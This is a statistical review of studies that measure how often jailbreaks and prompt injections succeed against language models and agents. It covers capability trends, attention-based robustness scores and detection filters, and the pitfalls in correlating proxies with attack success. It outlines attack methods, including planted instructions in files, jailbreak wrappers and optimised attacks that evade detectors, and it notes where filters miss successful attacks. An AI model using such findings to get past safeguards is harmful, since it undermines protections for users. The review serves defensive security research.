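Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack other language models. They removed the safety training from 22 attackers and tested them against 29 targets, using four attack methods and up to 25 attempts per request. Each pair's ASR was the highest that any of the four methods achieved on 50 harmful requests. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

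Attacks succeeded more often with more capable attackers and less often against more capable targets. Attack success rate (ASR) declined gradually across targets with MMLU-Pro scores up to about 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly above that. After Panfilov and colleagues excluded four models, a curve of this shape accounted for 83% of the variance in ASR across targets (R² = 0.83).

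They also fitted a formula for individual pairs. It relates the log-odds of success, ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)), to a capability gap, the log-odds of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the log-odds of the target's:

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = 1.73 \times \text{gap} - 0.79.$$

The two numbers are medians over the targets. According to the formula, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests, and an attacker that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro succeeds on about 8% against a target that scores 73%.

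The study's "more than 600" attacker-target pairs aren't independent. The 22 pairs for each target share that target's safety training, and the 29 pairs for each attacker share that attacker's skills. Treating all the pairs as separate evidence would be pseudoreplication, which Panfilov and colleagues avoid when they plot one point per target. That leaves 29 data points for the question of whether capable targets are harder to attack, and some of those targets come from the same families.

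A more serious concern is the exclusion of four models, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which resisted attacks much better than their capability would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, and note that Llama 2 also refuses some harmless requests. Safety training and capability usually increase together in newer models, so models with much more of one than the other are the best evidence on which of them lowers ASR. In these four, safety training appears to have mattered more. The R² of 0.83 measures how well capability predicts ASR when developers' safety training is fairly typical, and provides little evidence about what causes resistance.

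Panfilov and colleagues describe their result as consistent with *Safetywashing*, which reported negative correlations for jailbreaks. But those correlations were with attack failure, so the two studies found opposite relations.

The evidence on prompt injection is less certain. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public contest in which ASR correlated with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, at r = −0.31 (p = 0.3). The p-value is consistent with a sample of all 13 models, which would give a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to 0.29. The paper calls the correlation weak, but the interval also includes strong negative correlations.

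Individual models provide evidence for both views. Among the three Claude models, ASR fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had ASRs of 8.5% and 4.8%, despite both scoring around 85% on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA scores came from outside sources, and most models in the contest ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores may not reflect the models' capability during the contest.

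In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models in ten simulated applications, such as a travel planner reading a malicious website. They collected 194,331 attacks from players of an online game and kept 210 of the most effective. Each model's vulnerability score was the average success of these attacks over five repetitions.

They plotted this score against several possible causes and described the trends in words, without coefficients. Vulnerability clearly fell as scores on an index of agent tasks rose, but the two most capable models ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Newer models did slightly better than older ones. In the main text they describe this as superior security, but in the plot's caption they call the improvement very small and advise caution. Vulnerability showed only limited trends with price and number of parameters.

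Bazinska and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the same family. With reasoning switched off, larger models had no significant advantage and were sometimes worse. They were modestly better with reasoning on, mostly because the very smallest models did badly. Models in a family tend to share a release date and much of their training, so these results suggest that size has little effect by itself. In studies that mix many families, an apparent effect of size may come from something else.

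### How attacks and model samples change the answer

Several differences between the studies could explain why capability sometimes appears to raise ASR and sometimes to lower it. One is that many attacks succeed only if the target complies and its answer is good enough for the judge to count it as harmful. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Complies | Compliant answers good enough to count | ASR |
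|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Medium | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Large | 30% | 90% | 27% |

A study of small and medium models would conclude that capability makes models easier to attack, one of medium and large models would conclude the opposite, and one of all three would find almost no linear relation. The base-model results in *Safetywashing*, where ASR rose steeply with capability, fit this account. Base models have had little or no training to refuse, so differences in their ASR would come mainly from answer quality.

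Some attacks depend even more directly on the target's abilities. Bijection learning, for example, fails on a model too weak to learn the cipher, which may be why it worked better on Mistral-7B than on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

The correlation between capability and ASR also depends on the strength of the attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that ASR fell fastest once targets were more capable than their attackers. Stronger attackers would have put more of the targets on the flatter part of the curve and weakened the correlation. The contest shows a similar effect for attacks written by people. The organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models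 will therefore make strong models look safer than one built from attacks on strong models would.

Release date can distort the comparison in the same way. On the rerun attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 45% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro had 16%. Google may have improved the model, but 344 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were designed against Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can also train new models to resist attacks that are already public. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their most effective attacks partly to prevent this. They also found no clear difference in vulnerability between the seven models that players had attacked and the rest.

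Finally, the samples cover different ranges, and a narrower range lowers r. *Safetywashing* included models with from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters. The contest tested 13 models that its organisers describe as frontier models.

Even two studies of prompt injection in recent models can disagree about which of two models is more secure. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more secure than the larger Sonnet 4.5 in the tests by Bazinska and colleagues, with or without reasoning. In the contest, Haiku had the higher attack success rate, although it was allowed to reason and Sonnet was not.

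These conflicts matter for any proxy that mainly reflects capability. A high score on such a proxy would have gone with slightly higher ASR on the chat models in *Safetywashing*, but with much lower ASR on most of the targets that Panfilov and colleagues tested. A team that validated the proxy on one set of models and then used it on the other would have ranked many models in the second set in the wrong order.

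### Partial correlation

A team with capability scores for its models can use partial correlation to estimate how much of the correlation between proxy and ASR remains after accounting for capability. The team fits a straight line predicting the proxy from capability and records how far above or below the line each model falls. It does the same for ASR, then correlates the two sets of differences.

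The team can also calculate it from three ordinary correlations. Let x be the proxy, y ASR and c capability. If all three have a variance of 1, the distances for the proxy have variance $1-r_{xc}^2$, those for ASR have variance $1-r_{yc}^2$, and their covariance is $r_{xy}-r_{xc}r_{yc}$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r_{xy\cdot c}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}.$$

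The product in the numerator is the correlation that capability would produce by itself.

Suppose that a proxy correlates with ASR at 0.90 and with capability at 0.95, and that capability correlates with ASR at 0.93. The product is 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835, so the numerator is only 0.0165. The denominator is √(0.0975 × 0.1351), or 0.115, and the partial correlation is 0.14. (If capable models had lower scores on both the proxy and ASR, the two correlations with capability would be negative and the answer would be the same.)

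A high correlation like 0.90 was nearly inevitable here. With the two capability correlations fixed at 0.95 and 0.93, r can only lie between 0.77 and 1.00. Even if the variation in the proxy not explained by capability were perfectly negatively correlated with that in ASR, the proxy would still correlate with ASR at 0.77.

### Where adjustment goes wrong

Partial correlations are even less precise than ordinary ones. The Fisher interval is calculated as before, but with a standard error of 1/√(k−3−m), where m is the number of variables the team adjusts for. When adjusting for one variable, the interval around 0.14 runs from −0.58 to 0.74 with ten models and from −0.95 to 0.97 with five. With four, the interval is undefined. A study of eight models that adjusted for capability, size and date together would have the same standard error as an unadjusted study of five.

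The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in its input correlations. If the correlation between proxy and ASR were 0.93 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.41 instead of 0.14; at 0.87, it would be −0.12. All three values are well within chance variation for ten models, so a partial correlation near zero in a small study can't prove that a proxy is redundant.

If capability is measured with error, adjusting for it removes only part of its influence. Suppose that capability is the only link between the proxy and ASR, and that its true correlations with them are 0.95 and 0.93. The correct partial correlation is then zero. If the team's capability score has a reliability of 0.8, both correlations with it are multiplied by √0.8, which reduces them to 0.85 and 0.83. The correlation between the proxy and ASR stays at 0.88, so the partial correlation is 0.60. Even with a reliability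 of 0.95, it would be 0.28.

A single benchmark is probably not reliable enough to control for capability. Across the chat models in *Safetywashing*, MMLU correlated with the combined capability score at 0.83, so the two rankings shared about 70% of their variance. Controlling for a score that combines many benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues used, should remove more of capability's influence. The scores also need to come from the same model versions and reasoning settings that the attacks targeted.

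Size is harder to adjust for because many developers don't disclose it. Bazinska and colleagues could plot parameter counts only for models with public weights, and Ren and colleagues could estimate training compute for 21 of their 26 chat models. Dropping the closed models changes the population the result describes. Price can be used instead of size, but it also reflects unrelated commercial decisions. Closed models may also come with filters added by the provider, as Bazinska and colleagues point out, so comparing open and closed models mixes the resistance of the model with that of its filters.

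Adjusting can also remove a real effect, which statisticians call over-adjustment. Suppose a proxy measures how carefully a model reasons before it acts, and careful reasoning both raises benchmark scores and helps the model recognise an attack. Capability would then lie partly on the causal path from reasoning to ASR, so holding capability constant would block that part of the path and make a useful proxy look worthless. Bazinska and colleagues did find that switching on reasoning lowered the vulnerability of most models, with two of the smallest among the exceptions.

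Adjusting for capability scores can also create a correlation where none existed. For example, suppose that size raises capability scores, heavy safety training slightly lowers them, and size and safety training are otherwise unrelated. Among models with equal scores, the larger ones will tend to have had heavier safety training, because something must have held their scores down. A proxy that only measured size would then appear to predict ASR after the adjustment, although it was unrelated to ASR before.

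The correlations can't show which diagram is right, because a confounder and a step on the causal path can produce the same three numbers. A team has to decide from what it knows about the models, preferably before looking at the results, and should report r with and without the adjustment. If the team only wants to predict ASR, it doesn't matter if the proxy works because it tracks capability, as long as new models resemble the old ones and the proxy still predicts better than capability scores, which are already public for most models.

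## Few task dimensions and many possible correlations

Even when a proxy predicts ASR better than capability scores do, the study has usually covered only three to five types of task, such as summarising or translating, and a few types of attack. Whether its results apply to other tasks and attacks depends on how much a model's vulnerability changes from task to task. With several tasks, researchers are also tempted to count every combination of model and task as a separate data point, or to calculate many correlations and report the best one.

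### Tasks as a sample

Educational researchers face a similar problem when they grade students on a few essays. They use generalisability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source, to estimate how well scores would generalise to other tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its writing tasks as random, meaning as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. It treats the two task types as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to those types.

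For language models, the relevant variation in ASR has three parts. Some models are more vulnerable than others on every task (variance $V_m$). Some are unusually weak on particular tasks ($V_{mt}$). The rest varies from prompt to prompt ($V_p$). A task that is harder for every model moves all the scores together and doesn't affect the comparison. If a team averages ASR over $n_t$ tasks with $n_p$ prompts each, the reliability of that average as a guide to other tasks is

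$$G = \frac{V_m}{V_m + \dfrac{V_{mt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{V_p}{n_t\,n_p}}.$$

Adding prompts within a task shrinks only the last term of the denominator. The middle term doesn't contain $n_p$, so only more tasks can reduce it. In the table, $V_m$ and $V_{mt}$ are both 100 (standard deviations of 10 points). $V_p$ is 2,400, roughly the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 40% success rate.

| Tasks | Prompts per task | Total prompts | G |
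|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.79 |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.80 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.93 |

Two hundred prompts spread over twenty tasks are more informative than two thousand on four tasks.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores from language-model judges and found the same kind of ceiling with judges in place of tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, scores from a single judge could not reach a G of 0.8 however many questions the test contained. The ceiling was 0.798 with six current judges and 0.600 after adding three more, one of them deliberately weak. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring each separately. The size of the interaction depends on the design, so a team has to measure it.

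Variance can split very differently for different kinds of task. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 15 multilingual benchmarks. On tests of knowledge and understanding, general differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance, and differences specific to one model on one benchmark accounted for 13.6%. On reasoning tests, the figures were 12.7% and 46.3%. If we ignore the other sources of variance, one understanding benchmark has a G of 0.83 and one reasoning benchmark has a G of 0.22. Averaging the six reasoning benchmarks raises the latter to 0.62, and reaching 0.8 would take about 15 such benchmarks.

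Those figures describe ability, and seven models give only rough estimates. For safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. The combined score had a G of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. If G is 0.25, the attenuation formula implies that even a perfect measure of the models' general safety would correlate with the combined score at only about 0.5. The interval is too wide to show whether G is low or high, but some of the interactions were large. For example, a scaffold that breaks a question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same sycophancy questions.

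### When the proxy and ASR use the same tasks

Task-specific weaknesses can make a proxy look better at predicting ASR on new tasks than it is. Suppose a proxy matches ASR exactly for every model on every task. If a team measures both on the same four tasks with unlimited prompts, their correlation is 1. If the team uses those proxy scores to predict ASR on four new tasks, the expected correlation is $V_m/(V_m+V_{mt}/4)$, or 0.80 with the variances in the table. With one tested task and one new task, it is 0.50. The correlation drops because the proxy scores include each model's weaknesses on the tested tasks, which don't carry over to the new ones.

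Splitting the prompts within each task wouldn't reveal this, because both halves would contain the same task-specific weaknesses. The team has to calculate the proxy on some tasks and ASR on others. But if a company will use a model only for the four tested tasks, the correlation of 1 is the right answer, because the company wants to detect weaknesses on those tasks.

### 144 points from six models

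*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest correlations in this literature, a Spearman's rho of −0.99 between a robustness score and ASR under prompt injection. It covers 144 points from six models, four tasks (sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension) and six levels of instruction. The lowest level, L0, just describes the task. Each later level adds a protection, up to L5, which repeats the task after the data and tells the model to ignore any commands in the data.

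The score uses attention heads, the components of a model that assign weights to earlier parts of the text. Just before the model starts its answer, Qin and colleagues measure how each head divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the data that may contain an attack:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{attention to instructions}}{\text{attention to instructions} + \text{attention to data}}.$$

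A logistic regression then combines the ratios from all the heads into a probability that the attack will succeed. The robustness score for a model and an instruction is 1 minus the average of these probabilities over many attacks.

Qin and colleagues ran attacks on each model and recorded which ones succeeded. They fitted a separate regression to these results for each of the 24 model-task pairs, using attacks at all six instruction levels. They then calculated the score on held-out attacks and compared it with ASR on the same attacks.

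This procedure nearly guarantees part of the agreement. The paper notes that the score equals 1 − ASR whenever the average predicted probability equals the actual success rate. Logistic regression makes the two equal on its training data if the penalty on large weights excludes the intercept, as in the paper's formula. The best-fitting intercept makes the predicted probabilities add up to the number of successes, even if the attention ratios do not help predict success. The held-back attacks come from the same pool, so the averages should nearly match there too.

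The published tables for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, make it possible to check. The figures below are averages over the four tasks.

| Instruction level | Robustness score | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.206 | 0.169 |
| L1 | 0.184 | 0.159 |
| L2 | 0.390 | 0.364 |
| L3 | 0.455 | 0.409 |
| L4 | 0.748 | 0.802 |
| L5 | 0.837 | 0.880 |
| Average | 0.470 | 0.464 |

The two averages differ by less than one point, as expected from the fitting. The intercept can't explain the rest of the table, where the score rises and falls with actual resistance across the six levels and is never off by more than about 5 points. This is evidence that the attention ratios carry information about how well an instruction protects a given model. The score even follows resistance when it drops, as it often did when the instructions were moved into the system prompt (L1). On sentiment classification,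 for example, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks at L0 but only 235 at L1.

A developer who has fitted the regression could therefore use the score to compare these six instructions on one of these models. To support a claim about a seventh instruction, the researchers would need to fit the regression without one of the six and then predict the result for that instruction. To support a claim about a new task, they would need to hold out a task in the same way. The paper tests transfer between attack types, but only for a second regression that detects whether an injection is present.

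The correlation of −0.99 is much weaker evidence that the score can rank models. A regression fitted to one model can't be applied to another, because its weights are specific to that model's attention heads. Scoring a new model therefore requires attacking it first. The fitting also brings each model's average score close to its average resistance, so even a correlation across the six model averages would be little evidence about the attention ratios.

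Most of the variation behind the correlation is between instruction levels rather than between models. The paper gives each model's score at each level, averaged over tasks. Of the variation in those 36 averages, 70% lies between instruction levels, 12% between models, and 18% in particular combinations of the two. The ranking of the models also changes with the instruction level. Qwen3-32B has the lowest score of the six at L0 and the highest at L5, and the rank correlation between the models' scores at those two levels is −0.77. A study that used only L0 and a study that used only L5 would therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions about which models are robust.

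The main results also rest on six types of fixed-template attack. Qin and colleagues tried computer-optimised attacks against Qwen3-8B, on sentiment classification at L3, and ASR rose from 10% with the templates to between 90% and 100%. The optimised attacks were also designed to evade the regressions, and in the hardest case the share of successful attacks that the regressions caught fell from 94% to 73%. A score validated on the templates may therefore be less accurate for stronger attacks.

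### Clustering by model and by task together

Treating 24 combinations of six models and four tasks as independent is pseudoreplication in two directions. Two points from the same model share that model's general strengths, and two points from the same task share its difficulty. The formula for related models extends to this case. Let $a_x$ and $a_y$ be the shares of variance in the proxy and ASR that lie between models, and $b_x$ and $b_y$ the shares that lie between tasks. If the proxy has no relation to ASR, k models and $n_t$ tasks are worth about

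$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{k\,n_t}{1+(n_t-1)\,a_x a_y+(k-1)\,b_x b_y}$$

independent points. Each point has $n_t-1$ others from the same model and $k-1$ others from the same task, which is where the two added terms come from.

With six models and four tasks, model shares of 0.7 and task shares of 0.2 make the 24 points equivalent to about 9 independent ones. Increasing the tasks from four to sixty raises the total to 360 points but the effective number only to 12. More tasks make each model's average a better guide to its general vulnerability, but the sample still has only six models. If most of the variation lies between tasks, the number of tasks limits the effective number. With model shares of 0.1 and task shares of 0.7, the original 24 points are equivalent to about 7, and adding models could never raise that above about 8.

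Statistical software can cluster standard errors by model and by task at the same time. It adds the variance from clustering by model to the variance from clustering by task, then subtracts the part that both include. Like clustering by family, this method is unreliable with so few groups.

The alternative is a regression with crossed random effects, which gives every model, every task and every combination of the two its own adjustment. Leaving out one of these adjustments can change the result. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), six models answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. A regression with adjustments for subjects gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding an adjustment for each question reduced it to 1.30, because the models all answered the same questions.

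For a small study, calculating the correlation across models separately for each task is simpler. Six models and four tasks give four correlations, each with a wide confidence interval because it is based on only six models. A single permutation test can cover all the tasks if it keeps each model's ASRs together when shuffling them across models. With six models, there are 720 possible arrangements, regardless of the number of tasks.

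### The largest of twelve correlations

Suppose that a proxy has four dimensions, such as separate scores for four types of task, and that a team compares each one with ASR under three attacks on five models. That makes 12 correlations. With no real relation, each has a 3.7% chance of lying beyond ±0.9. If the 12 were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

$$1-(1-0.0374)^{12} \approx 0.37.$$

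In half of such studies, the largest correlation would exceed 0.87 in absolute value. Reporting only that correlation, with its unadjusted p-value, would make a chance result look like a real relationship.

In a real study like this, the 12 correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same five models. The dimensions also tend to rise and fall together, as do the three ASRs. If the three attacks produced identical ASRs, there would be only four different correlations, and the chance of at least one beyond ±0.9 would be at most about 15%.

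Mandujano Reyes measured this effect in a related problem by simulating four equally good models and testing all six pairs for a difference at the 5% level. The simulated rate of at least one false positive was 19%, almost four times the intended 5%. Six independent tests would give a rate of 26%, but the rate here was lower because the pairs share models. In the study of 1,497 real questions, five of the 15 differences between models were significant before correction for multiple tests and three were significant afterwards.

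The Bonferroni correction accounts for searching through many correlations by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 12 correlations the threshold becomes 0.0042, which requires a Pearson's r of about 0.98 with five models. No rank correlation over five models can be significant at that threshold. The correction is too strict when the correlations are largely redundant.

A permutation test on the largest correlation accounts for the overlap among the correlations. The team first finds the largest of its 12 correlations in absolute value. It then reassigns the ASRs among the models, keeping each model's three ASRs together and leaving the four proxy scores in place. This breaks any link between the proxy and ASR but preserves the relations among the dimensions and among the attacks. The team records the largest absolute correlation for each of the 120 possible arrangements.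 The corrected p-value is the share of arrangements in which that correlation is at least as large as the one observed.

Suppose the test uses rank correlation and there is only one attack. The four dimensions rank five models in four different orders, one of which matches the ASR ranking perfectly. Tested alone, that dimension has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, because 2 of the 120 possible arrangements match or reverse its order. The corrected test counts every arrangement that matches or reverses the order of at least one dimension. If no order is the reverse of another, there are eight such arrangements, and the p-value is 8/120, or 0.067. If all four dimensions rank the models identically, there are only two, and the p-value is again 0.017.

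With three attacks, up to 24 of the 120 arrangements of the five models can produce a perfect correlation. The corrected p-value can therefore be as high as 0.20 even though one dimension ranks all five models in the right order. With six models, it would be at most 24/720, or 0.033.

The shuffled calculation has to include every analysis the team tried. If the team tested ten versions of the proxy, two judges and several subsets of prompts, and would have reported whichever combination worked best, each shuffle must use the largest correlation across all those combinations. Choosing one correlation before seeing the data avoids the problem.

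### Alignment benchmarks and robustness in vision models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran a much larger search with image classifiers. They asked whether models that process images more like people and other primates do are also harder to attack. The attacks were adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. With 106 benchmarks and three attack strengths, the study produced 318 correlations across 118 models.

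The benchmarks fell into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones test its performance on distorted or unfamiliar images. The average score in each group predicted robustness poorly. The neural average explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack (an absolute correlation of about 0.36), the behavioural average 7.1% (about 0.27) and the engineering average 27% (about 0.52).

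Correlations with robustness varied widely across individual benchmarks. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks, while engineering benchmarks had some of the most positive and most negative correlations. The strongest positive correlations came from benchmarks of texture or shape, such as tests of whether a model identifies an object by its outline when the surface pattern suggests a different object. Hoak and colleagues conclude that averaging had hidden some strong predictors.

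Averaging can do that, but picking the strongest of 106 benchmarks also favors correlations that are high by chance. If the 118 models were independent and no benchmark were related to robustness, the largest of 106 independent correlations would typically be about 0.25, so chance would be very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.6. But the models include nine numbered versions of a network called ReAlnet and many variants of ResNet-50, so they are probably not independent. If the effective number of models were 20, the largest correlation produced by chance would typically be about 0.58.

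The leading benchmarks' common theme is some evidence against pure luck, since unrelated benchmarks would be unlikely to share one. However, several of them use similar images with conflicting shapes and textures, so their scores probably rise and fall together. If one of these benchmarks correlates with attack success by chance, the others could too.

The study reports no correction for the search and no test on models held back from it. Both are feasible with 118 models. The researchers could choose the best benchmarks using half of the model families and test only those on the other half. They could also run the permutation test on the largest correlation, moving families as blocks. Some models on the list, such as two labelled "resnet50 robust", appear to have been trained against attacks, so the researchers should recalculate the correlations without them.

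A confirmatory test would also need a clear prediction. The paper's conclusion describes the best benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but models that rely on shape score higher on several of them. Before testing new models, researchers would have to state which preference they expect more robust models to have.

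## Differences between models and changes within one model

A developer may read that models with better proxy scores resist more attacks and try to improve its own model's score. A security team may use the same score to decide which prompts to block. Both uses assume that the score is related to attack success within one model, across its versions in the first case and across the prompts it receives in the second. A cross-model correlation doesn't measure either relation, even when it comes from many unrelated models tested on many tasks.

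### Robinson's ecological correlations

The best-known demonstration comes from sociology. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to correlate race with illiteracy at three levels. The first two correlations compared nine large regions and then the 48 states, using the percentage of residents in each who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate. The third compared the 97 million individuals aged ten or over. The paper did the same for foreign birth and illiteracy.

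| Correlation with illiteracy | 9 regions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Foreign birth | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

For foreign birth, even the sign changes. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (9.9% against 3.1%). But regions with many immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. (A recheck in 2011 found an error in the state data and changed −0.526 to −0.46.)

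Robinson called a correlation between groups an ecological correlation, and statisticians now use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring from one how individuals behave. Robinson wasn't the first to warn against this. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

A model's ASR is the same kind of number as a region's illiteracy rate. Each attack attempt is an individual that succeeds or fails, and the model is the region it belongs to. Robinson derived a formula that links the correlations at the two levels. Rearranged, it is

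$$r_{\text{all}} = \eta_x\,\eta_y\,r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{all}}$ is the correlation over all attempts pooled, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation across the models' averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each model's averages from its attempts. The squares $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_y^2$ are the shares of the variance in the proxy and in success that lie between models. Either $r_{\text{between}}$ or $r_{\text{within}}$ can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the other is.

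Some epidemiologists have read too much into Robinson, believing that correlations between individuals are always closer to the truth than correlations between groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises this belief. A company choosing between models to buy wants to know how they differ, so a correlation across models is the right kind of evidence for that decision.

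### Run length and attack success in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark, reports correlations both across and within models. It tested 19 models as agents that complete computer tasks by typing commands, with instructions planted in the files and program output that the agents would read. Combining 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios gave 26,220 attacked runs without any defence. A language-model judge decided which attacks succeeded. The models' attack success rates (ASRs) averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

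They compared each model's attack success rate (ASR) with the average length of its runs on the same tasks without an attack. A link is plausible because an agent that takes more steps has more opportunities to read a planted instruction. They also compared ASR with MMLU-Pro scores, a measure of capability. The intervals below use the standard Fisher formula.

| Comparison | Data points | r | 95% interval |
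|---|---|---|---|
| ASR and run length, across models | 15 models | 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| ASR and MMLU-Pro, across models | 16 models | −0.28 | −0.68 to 0.25 |
| Success and run length, within models | 21,532 runs | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

Both correlations across models leave out three of the 19 models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). The comparison with run length also leaves out Claude 3 Haiku, which has no runs without an attack. With the remaining 15 models, a correlation of 0.50 has a p-value of about 0.06. The true correlation across models could therefore be close to zero, so the contrast between 0.50 and 0.00 is only suggestive.

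Omitting GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 may also affect the MMLU-Pro result. They are among the most capable models in the study, and the average of their ASRs (26.3% and 12.6%) is almost exactly the same as that of the 16 plotted models, so including them would probably move the correlation of −0.28 closer to zero.

The interval for the within-model correlation is too narrow because it treats all 21,532 runs as independent. Runs on the same task are related, since some tasks are much easier to attack than others (average ASR by task ranges from 4.6% to 51.6%). If the task alone determined how long a run lasted, the formula for related models would reduce the 21,532 runs to about 330 independent ones, and the interval would widen to −0.11 to 0.11.

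Correlations over single runs also tend to be small, because a run can only succeed or fail. Even if length explained every difference in ASR between the tasks, r could reach only about 0.34. The result still rules out a strong relation within models, but the correlations of 0.00 and 0.50 aren't quite comparable.

Pooled data would show little of the cross-model relation. Only about 6% of the variance in whether a run succeeds lies between the 15 models. By Robinson's formula, if there were no correlation within models, the correlation across all pooled runs could not exceed about √0.06 × 0.50, or 0.12.

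The results give little support to the idea that long runs make attacks succeed by exposing the agent to more planted text. If that were the main cause, attacks should succeed more often in a model's longer runs than in its shorter ones. If run length and attack success are related across models, something else about the models may explain it. One candidate is a spending limit. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR because its runs hit this limit, not because it was robust. If the limit also cut short its attack-free runs, it would have lowered both of the model's scores and strengthened the correlation.

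### Predicting which attempts succeed against one model

Two other studies concentrate on relations within models and find strong ones, but in opposite directions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested a proxy based on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. A small classifier uses these activations to estimate whether the model represents a piece of text as coming from a more trusted source than it really does. They measured this for 626 attempts, using 313 harmful requests, each combined once with an added text and once with a rewording of that text that made the same argument.

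Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest proxy scores and 90% of the time in the group with the highest. The rewording also worked as an experiment, because it changed the text but kept the request and the argument the same. It lowered the average proxy score from 79% to 29%, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The experiment is good evidence that the wording of the text affects success. The rise in success from 9% to 90% is weaker evidence for the proxy than it looks, because it mixes original and reworded texts. The originals had much higher scores, so they must make up most of the upper groups, and the reworded texts most of the lower ones. Any measure that could tell the two versions apart would therefore have shown a steep rise. A stricter test would check for the same rise among the original texts alone.

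A second experiment partly provides that test. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed command in 212 different templates and sampled 1,000 attempts from them. Success rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest, and the proxy still predicted success after they controlled for template type. The 1,000 attempts carry less information than 1,000 independent ones because each template appears about five times.

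The second study, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), shows how a proxy can work for the purpose its designers tested but mislead people who use it for another. The study examined a score that uses a model's attention to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It measured the score's accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

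Luo and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a jailbreak wrapped around it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score had an AUROC of 0.936 for plain requests and 0.803 for wrapped ones, so it still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well. Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeeded. Ranking those 27 successes against the 73 failures by score gave an AUROC of 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), which means a successful attack usually had a lower score than a failed one.

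A filter based on this score would block failed attacks more often than successful ones. Luo and colleagues set a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the filter blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8% (4 of 27) of those that would have succeeded.

The reversal makes sense if the model refuses when its internal signals of harm are strong. A successful attack may work by weakening those signals, in which case a low score would predict success. Luo and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the same internal features, using actual success as the label, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on requests it hadn't seen.

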